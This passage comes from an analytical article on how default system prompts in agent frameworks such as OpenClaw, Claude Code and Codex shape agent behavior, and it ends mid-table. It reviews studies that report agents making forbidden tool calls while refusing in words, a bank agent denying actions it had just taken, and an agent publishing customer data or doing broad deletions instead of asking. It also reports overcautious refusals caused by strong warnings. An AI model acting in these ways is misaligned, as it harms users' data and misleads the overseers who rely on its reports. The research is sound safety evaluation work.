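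Muse reported having the same files, including SOUL.md, MEMORY.md, USER.md and IDENTITY.md. It described its SOUL.md as a shortened version of OpenClaw's template that kept the central sentences almost word for word. A model's report about its own files is weak evidence, since models can invent such details. But the next day someone asked Nat Friedman, who leads product at Meta Superintelligence Labs, why the file names were identical and the SOUL.md text nearly identical. Friedman accepted the premise and said Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, had got these things exactly right.

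Friedman also wrote that OpenClaw had strongly inspired Muse but that Meta had built Muse from scratch, and Begeek's *Meta ne le cache plus* (2026) reports the same. The two statements are compatible, because a company can write all of its own code and still reuse a page of another project's text. OpenClaw's license permits this. Muse was installed about 2.8 million times in its first 12 days, so wording from a small open-source project, written for people who set up their own agents, quickly reached a much larger audience.

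The idea behind SOUL.md probably came from a commercial company. *What Makes an AI, Itself?*, on the SOUL.md website, links to Steinberger's site and begins with the discovery in December 2025 that Claude could partly reconstruct a document Anthropic had used to train it, which people called the "soul document". OpenClaw put its own version in an editable file, which Meta then adapted.

Meta changed the controls around the persona. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a separate component called Sentinel can allow an action Muse proposes, block it or send it to the user for approval. The template tells the agent to check before taking public actions that nobody requested. In OpenClaw, the agent can ignore that rule unless the operator has also set up approvals or tool restrictions. In Muse, Sentinel could still stop the action. The same persona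 rule can therefore matter much more in one product than in the other.

### Who can change a default

In an open-source project, anyone can propose new wording, but only maintainers can merge it. They can also change what the model receives without editing any prompt. Paixão and colleagues note that changing one line of code can switch which prompt file a model receives, and that some prompt text comes from other software packages or depends on a setting that turns features on and off. OpenCode users may change the base prompt just by choosing another model.

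Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex receives its model-specific prompts as data from a server. OpenAI could therefore revise them without users installing anything, and capturing the prompts once per release would miss any revisions made between releases. The public repository is a useful but incomplete record of what users received.

Some changes get more review than others. Most of the traced changes went through pull requests, where other developers can object, and only 7% of those pull requests lack a stated reason, compared with 38% of commits made outside pull requests. A stated reason doesn't show that anyone tested the new wording.

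*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a research system with much stricter rules, in which one AI agent repeatedly revises another agent's prompt and tools. The revising agent must tie every change to evidence of a specific failure and list it in a manifest, and the changes are evaluated in the next round. It also may not delete the rules in the original prompt, which had only three on behavior.

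This would solve the problem of unexplained changes, but it favors rules against failures that tests can detect. An agent that edits a file without asking may still pass every test of the finished code, so no failure would prompt the system to add a rule about asking. The ban on deleting original rules protects safeguards from careless removal, but it would also preserve instructions that a newer model no longer needs.

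### The case for publishing prompts

Paixão and colleagues argue for publication mainly on scientific grounds. If two studies use the same model and task but different releases of an agent, their results may differ because the agent's instructions changed between releases. They recommend reporting the exact release, the model settings, any project instructions and the enabled features, and archiving the captured instructions where possible. They also want maintainers to preserve the reasons for each revision, which outsiders can't recover for Claude Code because its development history is private.

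Users have a more direct interest. Someone whose agent has stopped asking before it edits files could check whether the maintainers changed a rule, instead of guessing whether the model, the project or the prompt caused it. A published system prompt wouldn't always be enough. The credit line in Claude Code, for example, is in a tool description. A useful disclosure would therefore include the whole assembled request and show what changed since the last release.

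Keeping prompts secret has some security value, because an attacker who knows the exact rules can look for gaps in them. Patsakis and colleagues reported totals by vendor instead of highlighting individual instructions that could help people evade safeguards. But secrecy is hard to maintain. In their sample, 35 of 62 vendors used at least one defense against prompt extraction or hostile instructions, and most of those relied only on telling the model not to reveal its prompt. The collection consists mainly of leaked prompts, so it shows that this defense often fails, though it can't show how often it works.

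Hiding the text achieves even less when an agent runs on the user's own computer. Paixão and colleagues captured 493 releases of Claude Code by redirecting its requests, without access to its source, and anyone with modest technical skill could do the same. Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, where users can't do this. Users of cloud agents therefore depend more on the company to publish its defaults.

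## How much does behavior change when the prompt changes?

The most direct way to measure a default prompt's effect is to run the same model on the same tasks, with the same tools and settings, both with and without the default text. Each version needs many runs, because a model can act differently when it gets the same input twice. For example, if an agent asks before deleting files half the time, it will ask fewer than three times or more than seven in about one of every nine batches of ten runs, so two small batches can look quite different even with identical prompts.

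Few published experiments meet all these conditions. Some change the tools along with the prompt. Others compare two prompts but never run the agent without either, so they show how the two differ but don't measure b0, the rate without the rule.

### Claude Code with Codex's prompt

Breunig's *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior* reported in February 2026 on a prompt swap carried out with nilenso. Two agents ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code harness, one with Claude Code's own system prompt and the other with Codex's. Both worked on problems from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks in real codebases.

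The agents worked differently from the start. With Codex's prompt, the agent read the documentation first, tried to understand the whole problem and then wrote the change once. With Claude Code's prompt, it tried something, looked at what broke and fixed it. This difference appeared in many of the problems. Every combination of prompt and model solved all the tasks in the chosen subset.

The prompt swap supports the claim that the system prompt changes how an agent works through a task. This can matter to users, because an agent that works by trial and error runs more half-finished code along the way. The swap can't support Breunig's broader conclusion that the system prompt determines whether a model reaches its best performance, because every agent succeeded and the experiment therefore could not show a difference in success.

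The post doesn't give the number of tasks, the number of runs per task or the variation between runs with the same prompt. It also doesn't mention replacing the tool descriptions. If those weren't replaced, the agent with Codex's prompt still received many of Anthropic's instructions, and replacing them too might have changed its behavior more.

### Thirteen agents on a social network

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), Wilson, Dang and colleagues at Columbia University varied more of the configuration. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, with about 400 sessions per agent. A control agent used OpenClaw's default files and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the other twelve, four had a different SOUL.md, four had a different model, and four had extra rules at the end of AGENTS.md, the file of working rules.

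| What differed from the control | Average words per message | Questions as a share of sentences | Communities joined in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 92 | 7.8% | 8 |
| SOUL.md | 9 to 261 | 0% to 23.4% | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 0% to 2.6% | 1 to 6 |
| AGENTS.md | 66 to 93 | 5.0% to 18.6% | 4 to 11 |

In their abstract, Wilson and colleagues call personality the dominant influence on behavior. For message length, that result depends on two personas written to be extreme. Oracle was instructed to prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph and never to ask questions. It averaged 9 words per message and asked no questions. Explainer was instructed to explain every idea fully and averaged 261 words. The other two personas averaged 84 and 122 words, a difference of 38, while the four agents that differed only in their model were up to 120 words apart.

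So a persona file can set message length if it contains instructions about length, a useful but not very surprising result. The experiment also reinforced the persona every 20 minutes by starting each session with a message telling the persona agents to engage "per your SOUL.md personality". Most users never remind an agent to follow its persona file.

The AGENTS.md results are less consistent. Two agents, Ghost and Sentinel, had the same cautious rules to prefer short responses and think carefully before joining new communities. Sentinel kept its memory between sessions, while Ghost had instructions to start fresh each time. Ghost wrote slightly longer messages than the control and took part in 11 communities, more than any other agent in the study, while Sentinel took part in four.

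Wilson and colleagues suggest that without memory, Ghost couldn't form an attachment to particular communities. That may be right, but each condition had only one agent. The 400 sessions describe that agent well but don't show how a second agent with the same files would have behaved, especially since each agent carried its history forward and reacted to other agents' posts.

The control took part in more communities than any of the four agents with other models, which the study attributes to the default system prompt. But those four agents had the same default files and took part in only one to six communities. The control's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is a more natural explanation. Another is the opening message, which mentioned SOUL.md for the control but not for those four agents.

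No agent ran without a SOUL.md, so the study can't measure the effect of OpenClaw's default persona. It also measures style and participation, not whether an agent leaks private data or acts without permission. The paper's later discussion is more qualified than its abstract and concludes that no configuration layer dominates on every measure.

### Adding a safety line

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) is the cleanest test of a safety instruction. It gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance, education and law, and asked them for data they shouldn't access. Some requests were plain, and others used jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safety training.

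All runs in a given field used the same base prompt, and only the text added at the end varied. One version added nothing. Another added instructions to check that an action was authorized before calling any tool, to leave sensitive personal data alone without explicit permission, and to explain any refusal if a request seemed to break privacy rules. A third added encouragement to use tools, such as "Call tools proactively". The table gives the share of runs in which the agent attempted a forbidden tool call. Each figure is based on roughly 750 runs.

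| Model | No addition | Safety line | Effect of safety line (points) | Tool encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 15 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 42 | 84% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 24 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 17 | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 34 | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 37 | 85% |

These are large effects for three sentences. Cartagena and Teixeira infer from Claude's narrow range that its safety comes mostly from training, and from GPT-5.2's wide range that much of its safety depends on the prompt. Claude's low starting rate fits that reading, but the prompt still affected its behavior. Proportionally, the line worked best on Claude, preventing three quarters of the forbidden calls, compared with about 60% for GPT-5.2 and 20% for DeepSeek.

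The study's data tools return everything they hold, so for most fields any call to one of them is forbidden, and an agent that calls no tools automatically counts as safe. Without the safety line, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one tool call, only 11% to 24% avoided a forbidden one, depending on the model, and Claude's large lead mostly disappeared. DeepSeek's odd improvement under tool encouragement has a similar explanation, since it made about half as many calls.

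The safety line may therefore work partly by making agents reluctant to use tools. That is fine when the request is illegitimate, but it would also affect users with legitimate requests. The study included permitted requests to test the scoring for false alarms. Forbidden calls on these requests were about as common with the safety line (1.9%) as without it (1.8%), but the runs don't show how often the agent still finished the job.

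The line also named the behavior under test, whereas OpenClaw's default Safety section concerns seeking power and bypassing oversight. There is no reason to expect that section to cut privacy violations by 42 points. The runs were short too, averaging one to three requests to the model. The figures are best read as the effect a targeted instruction can have in a fresh session.

Even with the safety line, the agent refused in words but also made a forbidden tool call in 219 runs. Anyone testing a prompt by reading only the agent's replies would have counted those runs as successes.

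### Instructions to finish the job

Instructions about how to do a task can also affect safety. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents received harmful requests together with skills (packaged task instructions). Removing the step-by-step procedures from the skills lowered the rate of unsafe actions by 19.4, 13.9 and 7.7 percentage points on three benchmarks. Removing the descriptions instead had mixed effects.

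Some of that drop could come from reduced ability, because an agent without a procedure may try to do the harmful thing and fail. Whether the agent refuses or fails hardly matters to the person who would have been harmed, but it matters more to a maintainer, because deleting instructions to make a model safer also makes it worse at legitimate work.

Codex's instructions to keep going until the task is resolved may be a more direct cause of trouble. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in five coding harnesses, each with its own prompts and tools. Each of the 212 tasks contained an opportunity for harm, such as leaking credentials or deleting protected data. A task counted as harmful if the agent did the damage in any of four runs, and the score excluded tasks whose harmless version the agent couldn't complete reliably.

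In one run, a user asked Kimi-K3, working in Codex, to finish some code and make a company's internal support files downloadable without a login. In its reasoning, the model noted that this would expose customer data and considered pausing. It then cited the approval setting and the instruction to work autonomously, decided that stopping to ask "isn't really an option", and published the files. In another run in Codex, Kimi-K3 interpreted the autonomy instruction as being about finishing tasks, not bypassing safety judgment, and stopped.

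The model's stated reasons clearly drew on the prompt, although a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of why it acted. Feng and colleagues had also turned off Codex's approvals and sandbox so that it could run unattended, which isn't a typical default and left the model with nobody to ask.

The wider results don't suggest that the "keep going" instruction generally causes harm. Models don't do consistently worse in Codex, which includes the instruction, than in Mini-SWE-agent, which doesn't.

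| Models tested in both harnesses | Harm rate in Codex compared with mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 48.6 points higher (77.0% against 28.4%) |
| Kimi-K3, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.8-Max | 2 to 5 points higher |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.7-Max | 3 to 5 points lower |

GLM-5.3 is the exception. But its harm rate was also 45.5% in Pi, which has no "keep going" instruction either, so something besides that wording must affect it. The tools, the format of the history and the rest of the prompt all differ between these harnesses. An easy way to measure how much the persistence sentences contribute would be to run GLM-5.3 in Codex with only those sentences deleted, but the benchmark didn't include that run.

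### Separating the prompt from the harness

If harnesses change behavior a great deal even when the wording stays the same, comparing products is a poor way to measure the effect of prompts. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, asked six models safety questions directly and through three simple harnesses, collecting 60,112 scored answers. One harness let the model reason and use small tools such as a calculator. Another added a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed the first answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, answered them in separate calls and combined the results.

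Averaged across models, the tool loop and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. Much of the map-reduce loss seems to come from a setup defect that usually left the multiple-choice options out of the separate calls. Restoring the options for a subset of questions recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4.

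Overall, the type of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Individual harnesses could still have a sizable effect. Map-reduce, for example, produced one additional unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The 0.5% is also an average over models that moved in opposite directions. On a test of sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

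Each harness came with its own prompts, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of the harness's structure from those of its prompts' wording, as Gringras acknowledges. A follow-up experiment comes closer by comparing three versions of a harness that made the same four calls and differed only in how strongly the instructions warned the model about bias or common misconceptions.

| Model | Bias questions: change from mild to strong warning | Misconception questions: change from mild to strong warning |
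|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −4.3 | +4.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −5.3 | +8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −9.6 | +7.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −12.0 | +12.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −22.6 | +10.3 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy on 300 questions per model. With the mild warning, every model's bias-test score in the four-call harness was within 4 points of its score when asked directly. For five of the six models, switching to the strong warning changed the score more than the extra calls had.

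The warning about bias made answers less accurate because the models became too cautious. On questions that came with a passage containing the answer, the models said the answer couldn't be determined 31.6% of the time under the strong warning, compared with 9.4% when asked directly. Cartagena and Teixeira's privacy experiment wasn't designed to detect this kind of side effect. The follow-up didn't include significance tests, but the effect was in the same direction in all six models.

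These are still answers to questions, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* are a poor guide to what an agent will do. A question describes a situation in a few tidy sentences and offers a few options, whereas an agent has to pick the relevant facts out of emails, files and tool results and can take many actions. They call their evidence preliminary, but the gap between words and tool calls in *Mind the GAP* also supports their argument.

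### A bank assistant in five harnesses

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) scored agents on their actions. Four open-weight models worked as customer-service agents in a simulated bank with a 1,746-word manual of conduct rules. Every harness used the same role prompt and tools. Each combination of model and harness handled 156 cases, and a case counted as correct if the agent took every required action and no forbidden ones.

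Averaged over the four models, the share of correct cases ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across the harnesses. The range was wider for qwen3.8-flash-next, from 82.1% to 93.6%, while the harness made almost no difference for deepseek-v4.1-flash. A test of whether harness effects varied by model fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07), so this variation is likely but not established.

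Comparing two of the five harnesses gives a rough test of how moving rules out of the prompt affects behavior. One included the whole manual in the system prompt, while the other required the agent to search for the rules it needed. The violation rate was 9.6% with the full manual and 11.5% with search, a difference that could be due to chance. With search, qwen3.8-flash-next fell from 89.7% correct to 82.1%, while deepseek-v4-flash rose from 84.6% to 89.7%. When the search failed to return a relevant section, the violation rate reached 17.1%.

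The most effective change was adding a reviewer, a second call to the same model that checked each proposed action and message against the manual. It cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without increasing refusals of legitimate requests, but used about 1.8 times as much input text. The reviewer is part of the harness, but it works by giving the model the same rules again with a different task, so its benefit comes partly from the prompt.

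Better placement of the rules made little difference when agents had to calculate a deadline from calendar dates. Customers could withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, and agents got 67% to 71% of these cases right in every harness. The reviewer didn't help, probably because it made the same arithmetic mistakes. Clearer wording in the prompt won't fix these errors, but a few lines of code that count the days would.

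The bank experiment also included a small test of contrary instructions. In half the cases, the system prompt added that the assistant was being evaluated on customer satisfaction and sales, and the customer claimed to be in a hurry. The violation rate was 9.7% in those cases and 8.8% in the rest, a difference that again could be chance. The rules in the manual were explicit, and a vague line about satisfaction apparently did little to override them.

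As in the privacy experiment, the conversation was an unreliable record of what the agent did. In 26% of the episodes with a violation, the agent told the customer that it hadn't taken an action it had just taken. For example, it might process a late withdrawal and then explain that the deadline had passed. The customer's scripted follow-up may have led to some of these denials, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

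### Choices that default prompts leave open

Default prompts have little influence on some choices because they don't address them. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* used 2,430 runs across versions of Claude Code to study which software tools coding agents pick when they build a new application. The excerpt it quotes from Claude Code's prompt doesn't name any particular tool and tells the model to follow a project's existing conventions, which a new project doesn't have.

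The agent nevertheless had strong preferences. All 86 of its recommendations for hosting JavaScript applications were for one company, Vercel. For managing an application's internal state, it chose the library Zustand in 57 of 88 responses and the older Redux in none. Ong attributes these preferences mainly to training data and reports that rewording a request produced the same choice about 76% of the time.

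That is decent evidence that these preferences don't come from the defaults, but it doesn't show that prompts couldn't change them. Ong reworded the user's request and never edited the system prompt. The 76% is also hard to judge without knowing how often the agent makes the same choice when the wording stays the same. Ong, whose company Amplifying sells such benchmarks to makers of developer tools, points out that one line in a project file, such as "Use Zustand for state", can determine the agent's choice.

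The model can also matter more than the default prompt when the prompt does address a subject. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) reports tests of six models in OpenClaw without additional defenses. The agent blocked 83% of attacks when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and 17% when it ran on DeepSeek V3.2. All six models presumably received the same default safety text, so the 66-point gap must come mostly from the models. The gap is larger than any effect of the safety line in *Mind the GAP*, although the comparison is loose because the attacks were different.

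*A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026), another audit of the same framework, suggests that a default rule can fail completely. OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md, in the April 2026 version that Wilson and colleagues reproduce, contains the lines "Don't run destructive commands without asking" and "When in doubt, ask". In the audit, the agent faced 34 test cases in six categories, one of which covered ambiguous instructions. In every ambiguous case, it filled in the missing details itself and took actions such as broad deletions instead of asking.

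If the agent in the February audit had the same lines, they prevented nothing in those cases. The category can't have included more than a handful of cases, and the rule might still work when the danger is more obvious. An agent has no reason to apply a rule about doubt if it doesn't recognize that an instruction is ambiguous.

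## What remains after users customize the defaults?

The OpenClaw audit suggests that a default rule can fail even when the model receives it. After customization, a rule may also fail for the simpler reason that the model no longer receives it. Whether that happens depends on how people make their changes as well as what they want to change. For example, a developer who only wants to rename an agent can end up deleting its safety instructions too.

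### Replacing, appending and adding files

Users can replace the system prompt, append text to it, add a project instruction file such as AGENTS.md, or edit a template such as SOUL.md. Appending text or adding a file leaves the maintainers' wording in the request. Replacing the prompt removes that wording, and editing a template can remove some or all of it.

Replacing the system prompt usually leaves other default text in place. For example, when a Codex user switches to a different instruction file in the configuration, the model still receives the tool definitions and the separate message about sandbox limits and permissions.

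Developers who replace the default prompt also stop receiving the maintainers' revisions to it. If the maintainers add a rule against deleting untracked files, an agent with instructions appended to the default gets the rule at its next update, but an agent with a replacement prompt doesn't. That can be an advantage for a developer who has tested one wording carefully and doesn't want it to change.

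General agent libraries often have less default text for users to replace. In the 2025 releases of LangChain's standard agent and CrewAI, the developer supplied most or all of the working rules.

### Claude Code's prompt in the Agent SDK

Anthropic's Agent SDK lets developers build agents on Claude Code's harness. It offers Claude Code's full system prompt as a preset, but developers have to select it.

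| What the developer does | System prompt the model receives |
|---|---|
| Sets nothing | A minimal prompt about calling tools, without Claude Code's security and safety instructions |
| Supplies a custom string | Only the developer's text |
| Appends to the preset | All of Claude Code's prompt, then the developer's text |
| Adds CLAUDE.md | Whichever of the above applies, since the file's contents go into the conversation instead |

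The first row is the easiest to get wrong. The command `claude -p`, which runs Claude Code without an interactive session, uses the full prompt by default. A team that moves a working script from that command to the SDK without selecting the preset loses the safety instructions, even though it deleted nothing.

The data company Snowflake chose the opposite default in the SDK for its coding agent, Cortex Code. A developer who sets nothing gets the full built-in prompt, and the documentation warns that replacing it removes the safety guardrails and the guidance on tools. This seems like the better design, because developers who haven't thought about the setting are the most likely to leave it alone.

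Anthropic advises developers to write their own prompt if their agent runs without a person approving each step, because Claude Code's prompt is written for supervised use. The exception is unattended coding jobs, such as automatically fixing style errors, where Claude Code's prompt still fits. The advice is reasonable, because rules for a supervised coding agent may not suit a support bot. But some of the least supervised agents will then run without Anthropic's safety text, and any safety instructions in their prompts will have to come from their developers.

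Even a change of tone can remove default guidance. Claude Code's output styles are saved instructions for the agent's role, tone and format. A custom style leaves out the preset's software engineering instructions unless it includes a line to keep them. Anthropic's example, a style for reviewing code, includes that line because reviewers benefit from the guidance on security and code quality. Someone who only wants shorter replies could easily omit the line and lose that guidance.

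### Default text that survives a replacement

A custom system prompt doesn't remove the commit instructions in the description of Claude Code's Bash tool. In Anthropic's example, a team writes its own prompt specifying commit messages like "PROJ-142: fix login redirect" with no credit line. To avoid conflicting instructions, the team has to blank two separate settings, for the credit line and the pull request footer, and turn off the Git instructions in the tool description.

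The model also still receives most system reminders, which are messages that the harness adds during a session. They include the contents of CLAUDE.md and the lists of available skills and subagents. Replacing the preset with a custom string removes the only sentence in the prompt explaining that these reminders come from the application and not from the user. Anthropic recommends that developers include an equivalent sentence in their own prompts.

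The SDK's message stream leaves out the reminders, so developers have to log the raw requests to check any of this.

A new prompt can also take effect later than the developer expects. Claude Code records the system prompt at a session's first request and reuses it when the session resumes. Any changes the developer made in the meantime have no effect until Claude Code compacts the history or the user starts a new session.

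Suppose a user switches a running agent to read-only mode, and the app applies the change by editing the system prompt and resuming the session. The model continues with the old prompt, so it may keep editing files. Anthropic advises putting the new rule in the next message or having a hook (a small program that runs at set points in the session) insert it into the conversation.

Developers can turn the recording off while they test wording, but the server then can't reuse earlier computation when the prompt changes. With the recording on, a researcher who deletes a default rule and resumes an old session would still be testing with the rule in place, and could wrongly conclude that removing it makes no difference.

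### Fixed sections and editable files in OpenClaw

Even if an OpenClaw user rewrites the agent's whole persona in SOUL.md, the system prompt still includes the fixed Safety section, because the harness adds it separately on every run.

This doesn't protect every safety rule. The rule against running destructive commands without asking is in the default AGENTS.md, which users can also edit, so it lasts only as long as they keep that line. Most people are more likely to have a folder deleted than to encounter an agent that seeks power, but the rule against destructive commands is easier to remove than the one against seeking power.

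The prompt the model receives doesn't always match the workspace files on disk. If a user deletes SOUL.md, OpenClaw inserts a short note that the file is missing rather than restoring the original wording. By default, it also includes at most 12,000 characters per file and 60,000 in total, and shortens anything longer, so a user who keeps adding rules to AGENTS.md could eventually lose some of them from the request. A hook can also replace the persona in SOUL.md with a different one when the harness assembles the prompt.

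OpenClaw can also run a session on Codex's harness. The model then receives OpenAI's Codex prompt, OpenClaw's instructions and the user's files. With GPT-5.5, these include both the user's persona and OpenAI's description of Codex's character. Neither project can fully predict the combination, because each controls only its own part.

Command approval settings have stronger protection. The tool an agent uses to edit OpenClaw's configuration does not let it change these settings, whatever the persona file contains. The operator can still change them by hand.

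### How many people keep the defaults?

There doesn't seem to be a good count of how many people keep a framework's default prompt. An unedited prompt leaves no trace in a project, and personal agents' workspaces are usually private. Someone could search GitHub for exact copies of OpenClaw's SOUL.md template, but people who publish their workspaces may not be typical users.

Studies of developers don't show which default prompts developers keep. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, examined 1,575 agent projects, but their research questions concern how developers use frameworks and what problems they meet. They found that combining several frameworks has become the dominant approach, so one project may inherit defaults from more than one source.

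Project instruction files are easier to count because many are public. They show what people add to the defaults, but not what they remove. The largest of the studies covered here, *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026), collected 12,110 files in the older .cursorrules format used by Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. People never changed 67.3% of the files after creating them.

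More established projects revise their files more often. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,303 instruction files for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, all from repositories with at least five GitHub stars. Depending on the agent, 59% to 67% of those files had changed in more than one commit. Most of the repositories in the Cursor study had a single maintainer, and Sun and colleagues suspect that many were toy projects, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

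Users often copy their custom instructions from other sources. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2025) examined Cursor rules from 401 repositories and found that 28.7% of the lines were exact duplicates. People copied them from similar projects, the documentation of software they used, and public template collections. Instructions aimed specifically at the model were duplicated more often than descriptions of the project. One file still contained the opening words of a chatbot's reply, "Okay, I can help you summarize this pattern".

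These templates aren't framework defaults, so the 28.7% can't replace the missing count. But it suggests that users who add a file don't necessarily choose each rule in it independently.

### Automatic approval

Permission settings are better evidence of what users change. Claude Code originally asked by default before running a command or modifying a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, describes how frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the requests by setting up a sandbox or using a flag that disables every permission prompt.

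The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on a 2026 study by Anthropic, reports that new users approved all of the agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users gave the agent more autonomy. The 20% figure is a share of sessions, so it doesn't show how many people used the setting at least once.

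In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which lets Claude Code continue without asking for each approval, the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. To support the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested.

The 97% figure is good evidence that most requests don't change what happens, but weaker evidence that manual approval was useless. A session with 50 requests would still include one or two refusals on average, and those refusals could be important. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, but people who choose auto mode may have been more productive already.

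Changing the approval setting can alter the effect of instructions nobody edited. In the *V3AST-Bench* run with approvals turned off, Kimi-K3 treated Codex's unedited instruction to work autonomously as a reason not to stop and ask.

### What project files leave to the defaults

When people write their own instructions, they mostly describe the project. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had researchers read 332 of these instruction files and label their contents. Testing appeared in 75.9%, details of how to write the code in 70.8%, the structure of the software in 68.1%, and security in only 14.8%.

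The two Cursor studies give different percentages because they count different things:

| Study | Sample | How common security guidance was |
|---|---|---|
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 332 files | 14.8% of files |
| Jiang and Nam | 401 repositories | 34% of repositories, 2% of lines |
| Sun and colleagues | 65 files | 4.2% of labeled passages |

Most of this guidance seems to concern the code the agent writes. The examples in Sun and colleagues include checking user input and preventing SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form. Such rules are useful, but they don't cover whether an agent should delete a database or upload a private file. Some files also add risks, such as one that documents a signing key with the default value "banana".

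Jiang and Nam found that 36% of repositories had at least one instruction about the agent's conduct, such as asking clarifying questions, checking assumptions or avoiding particular actions. These instructions made up about 2% of all lines.

For many projects, the framework's default is the only written rule about risky actions, because the project file doesn't address them. The default's wording therefore matters more than its small share of the request would suggest, unless the developer has replaced the system prompt. In that case, the project file probably won't supply the missing rule.

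A project file can override the default when both address the same subject. Claude Code introduces CLAUDE.md with an instruction to follow the file over default behavior, though the model may not comply.

### Why instruction files keep growing

People add instructions far more often than they remove them. In the files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied, the median commit deleted fewer than 15 words, while the median commit to a Claude Code file added 57. They also inspected 100 later commits by hand and found that 66 added instructions.

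In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's lifetime. Of the instructions that disappeared, 67.2% were lost in wholesale rewrites, where a single commit removed at least three quarters of the file. Chakrabarti also examined 52 files around the time of their first rewrite. The median file lost 73.1% of its instructions and then grew faster than before.

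Chakrabarti's explanation is that maintainers forget why they added a rule. Deleting it then seems risky, whereas adding another costs almost nothing. The model behind this is short. Let h(a) be the chance that someone deletes an instruction when it is a commits old:

h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a)

Here ρ(a) is the probability that the maintainers can still recover the reason for the instruction, and s(a) is the probability that it is unnecessary. Suppose ρ(a) shrinks by a constant proportion with each commit. The chances of deletion at all future ages then add up to a finite number, so some fraction S of instructions is never deleted. If people add A instructions per commit, the file will contain roughly A × S × t instructions after t commits, so it grows without limit.

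The fitted model implies that the reasons have a half-life of 3.1 commits and that 74.5% of instructions would never be deleted individually. The estimate excludes wholesale rewrites, which are what shrink the files.

Rules are deleted less often as they age, which is evidence against one alternative explanation, that rules are deleted because they become outdated. People may also delete bad rules early and keep the good ones, but Chakrabarti tested a version of this idea and it fit the data poorly. This evidence all comes from commit histories, and nobody observed what the maintainers remembered.

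Chakrabarti ran an experiment in which a model maintained a prompt over 51 rounds, learning only from feedback on whether the results met hidden requirements. Without comments, the prompts ended up 211.3% larger than the reference prompt. When the model could use comments to record why it had added each instruction, they were only 1.4% larger and met the same share of requirements (44%). In a shorter version of the test, comments borrowed from unrelated tasks also kept the prompts small, so a short prompt doesn't prove that the maintainer deleted the right things.

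Only 0.9% of the instructions in real repositories included a reason. Paixão and colleagues found the same problem among framework maintainers, who often don't explain their changes to default prompts. An agent may therefore receive two sets of old rules whose purpose nobody remembers, one from the framework and one from the project.

### Do project files change what agents do?

The most useful experiment for measuring how much a default rule still affects behavior after customization would run the agent with and without the rule, each time with and without a project file. The published studies keep the defaults and test only whether adding a file helps the agent complete programming tasks.

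Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written instruction files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average (p = 0.21), and model-written files lowered it by 2%, but both changes could be due to chance. Costs rose by up to 19% with the developers' files and by 23% with the model-written ones.

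The agents followed the files. They ran more tests, searched more of the code and used the recommended tools. When a file mentioned uv, a program for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that gap may exist because projects that mention uv probably use it. But on the same tasks, agents used such tools more with a file than without one.

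Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code and Codex with no project guidance, with the full AGENTS.md, and with reference pages that the agent could open when needed. Khatri ran each task three times in each condition.

| Guidance | Claude Code tasks solved | Codex tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
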